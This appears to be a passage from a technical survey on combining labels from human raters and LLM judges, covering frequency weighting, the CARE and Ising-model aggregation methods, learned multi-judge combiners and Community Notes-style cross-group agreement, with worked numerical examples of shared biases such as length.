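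Giving frequent workers less weight helps if they are less accurate than others. They were less accurate in two of four crowdsourcing datasets, partly because some people answered many tasks at random. With two labels per task, the weights raised the accuracy of a majority vote on those datasets from 76.9% to 80.9% and from 78.9% to 82.5%. With eight labels, the gain was at most 1.2 points. In simulations where frequent workers were more accurate, the weights made the result worse. On Taobao, the most experienced jurors showed the least bias towards their own side, so reducing their influence would probably have been a mistake. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't tell beforehand whether the weights will help, because finding out requires true labels.

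Their method corrects for how often people answer, which they distinguish from cognitive biases such as following the crowd. A similar scheme could give less weight to raters prone to a particular cognitive bias, but the developer would first have to measure how prone each rater is, for example by checking who switches to an answer after someone pads it with empty sentences. The weights would help only if raters differ, because if padding sways everyone equally, all raters get the same weight and the labels don't change.

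### CARE and the search for a hidden cause

Some methods try to infer a shared bias from the way judges' scores move together. They need many judges on the same items, so researchers have tested them mainly on model judges. CARE, the method developed by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that scores depend on the answer's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. It has four main steps:

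1. Calculate which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges. The result is a table of numbers called the precision matrix.
2. Split the table into S − L, where S contains a few direct links between particular judges and L contains the effects of a few hidden causes on many judges.
3. Extract the hidden causes from L and decide which one is quality.
4. Estimate each answer's quality from the judges' scores.

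CARE can separate the hidden causes mathematically, but the result doesn't show what each cause is. CARE assumes by default that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length has a bigger effect on the scores, CARE will treat length as quality and reward it. Where this assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers, so verified items are needed again.

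Separating the causes also requires judges who respond to them differently. If every judge's score is quality plus length, the scores show only the sum, so an excellent short answer can look the same as a mediocre long one. The exact theorem for CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, requires the judges' links to quality and to the confounder to be orthogonal, which means that the products of each judge's two links must add up to zero. That can't happen if every judge responds positively to both. The theorem allows small departures from this condition, but a bias that all judges share equally is a large departure.

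Another version, CARE-Tensor, drops that condition but needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It uses how the three groups' scores vary together to estimate the typical scores for good and bad answers with and without the confounder.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models as judges. The table gives CARE's accuracy on four of the datasets, measured against human preferences.

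| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat a majority vote on all four, sometimes by a wide margin. CARE-SVD was eight points worse than a majority vote on SHP, so a developer who chose the wrong version could lose accuracy and would need some reliable labels to notice. But on numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets. Its scores also changed the least on the edited answers, by an average of 0.38 points for decoration and 0.23 for fake citations.

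The hidden causes that CARE finds can suggest cues to investigate. In a dataset of peer reviews, one hidden cause had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In a safety dataset, the hidden cause's correlation with length was only 0.12, which leaves most of it unexplained. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that these correlations show what caused the scores. Because the reference labels came from people, a preference that people and models share would count as quality in these tests.

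### Ising models and patterns of agreement

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the links between judges directly. Their method borrows a formula that physicists use for magnets. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes when the right label is y is proportional to

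exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum runs over every pair of judges. The number h_j describes judge j's own tendency to vote "yes", and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. Both can depend on y.

Modelling the dependence between judges' votes, as an Ising model does, can reveal a right answer that a majority vote misses. Suppose judges nearly all agree on each toxic comment, but on a quarter of these comments they agree on "not toxic", perhaps because the insult is in slang that none of them knows. On harmless comments, they split about 60–40 in favour of "not toxic". A method that assumes independence will treat a unanimous "not toxic" as overwhelming evidence that a comment is harmless, and so be wrong on a quarter of the toxic comments. An Ising model can learn that near-unanimity in either direction is a sign of toxicity. Balasubramanian and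 colleagues prove that in cases like this, the best rule's error rate falls to zero as the number of judges grows, while the error rate of the method that assumes independence does not.

In experiments with six model judges, the Ising model was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted majority vote. The figures were 79% and 72% for toxic comments, and 68% and 61% for whether a summary was accurate.

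Toxic and harmless comments can produce different patterns of agreement, but the preference labels "A is better" and "B is better" can't if the order of the answers is random. Swapping the names A and B reverses every vote and the right label, but it doesn't change how the judges influence or resemble one another. The W terms are therefore the same for both labels and cancel out when the developer compares them, leaving a weighted vote, or a simple majority if all the judges are alike. The developer could instead ask whether the longer answer is better, since "yes" and "no" might produce different patterns, but would again have to suspect length beforehand.

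The model also needs a lot of overlap between judges. Six judges form 15 pairs, and the researchers had between 1,000 and 3,000 items to learn from. The 6,400 raters in HelpSteer3-Preference form more than 20 million pairs. Even if five raters had judged every comparison, there would be only about 405,000 cases of two raters judging the same comparison, so most pairs would have none. The guarantees also apply to the ideal rule with the correct parameter values, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have yet to extend them to the values their fitting procedure estimates.

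### Learning how to combine judges

If a developer has reference scores, a program can learn from them how to combine the judges' scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained such programs on the scores of ten model judges, each of which rated a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The reference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a professor and a child, rather than from people. The best program explained 58% of the variation in these scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores.

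The researchers then corrupted some of the reference scores used for training. When 30% of the simulated raters had random noise of about three points on a ten-point scale, the programs still explained more than half of the variation. They did less well with raters who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low, and worst with raters who squeezed all their scores into the range from 2 to 8. When half of the raters were affected in these ways, the programs explained less than 40% of the variation.

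This is weak evidence about preference labels, though. A rater who adds two points to every score, or avoids the ends of the scale, still ranks the same answer higher. None of the corrupted raters favoured a cue such as length, and that kind of bias could have changed which answer won.

Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores while leaving the reference scores alone. The simple average became up to 40% worse, while the learned programs remained fairly stable. A program can learn to correct a judge that is always too generous if the reference scores are reliable, but if they contain the same bias, the program will learn the bias instead.

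### Different raters and agreement across groups

A developer can also look for raters with opposite biases. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, half the pool chooses the longer one 62% of the time and the other half chooses it 38% of the time. The pool as a whole then has no preference for length. If only one applicant in ten favours short answers, a stratified draw could give these applicants half the places in the pool. If none do, the developer can't balance the pool this way. Kohli's results showed that choosing model judges from different companies doesn't guarantee balance either.

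Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts how user u will rate note n with a formula of the form

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term is positive when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The system estimates viewpoints from past ratings, and a note generally needs a high i_n to appear.

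Suppose 80% of raters share one viewpoint. A note that 90% of them and 30% of the others find helpful has 78% support overall, while a note that 70% of each group finds helpful has 70%. A majority vote would favour the first note. If we give the two groups equal weight, support for the first note falls to 60% and the second stays at 70%, so the second ranks higher.

For preference labels, the simplest version would keep a label only if a majority of each group chose the same answer. This works well on a bias that divides the groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other favour an answer because of its politics, two 15-person panels, one from each group, will almost always disagree, and the developer will keep no label. But the rule also discards a correct label whenever most of one group rejects the facts.

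Keeping a label only when panels from both groups agree does little to remove a bias that the groups share. For example, people on the political left and right may disagree about almost everything in two answers and still both prefer the one with tidier headings. Suppose a cue like this leads 60% of each group to the wrong answer. Each 15-person panel then has a 78.7% chance of choosing that answer by majority vote. Both panels choose the wrong answer 62% of the time and the right one 4.5% of the time, so 93% of the labels that the developer keeps are wrong.
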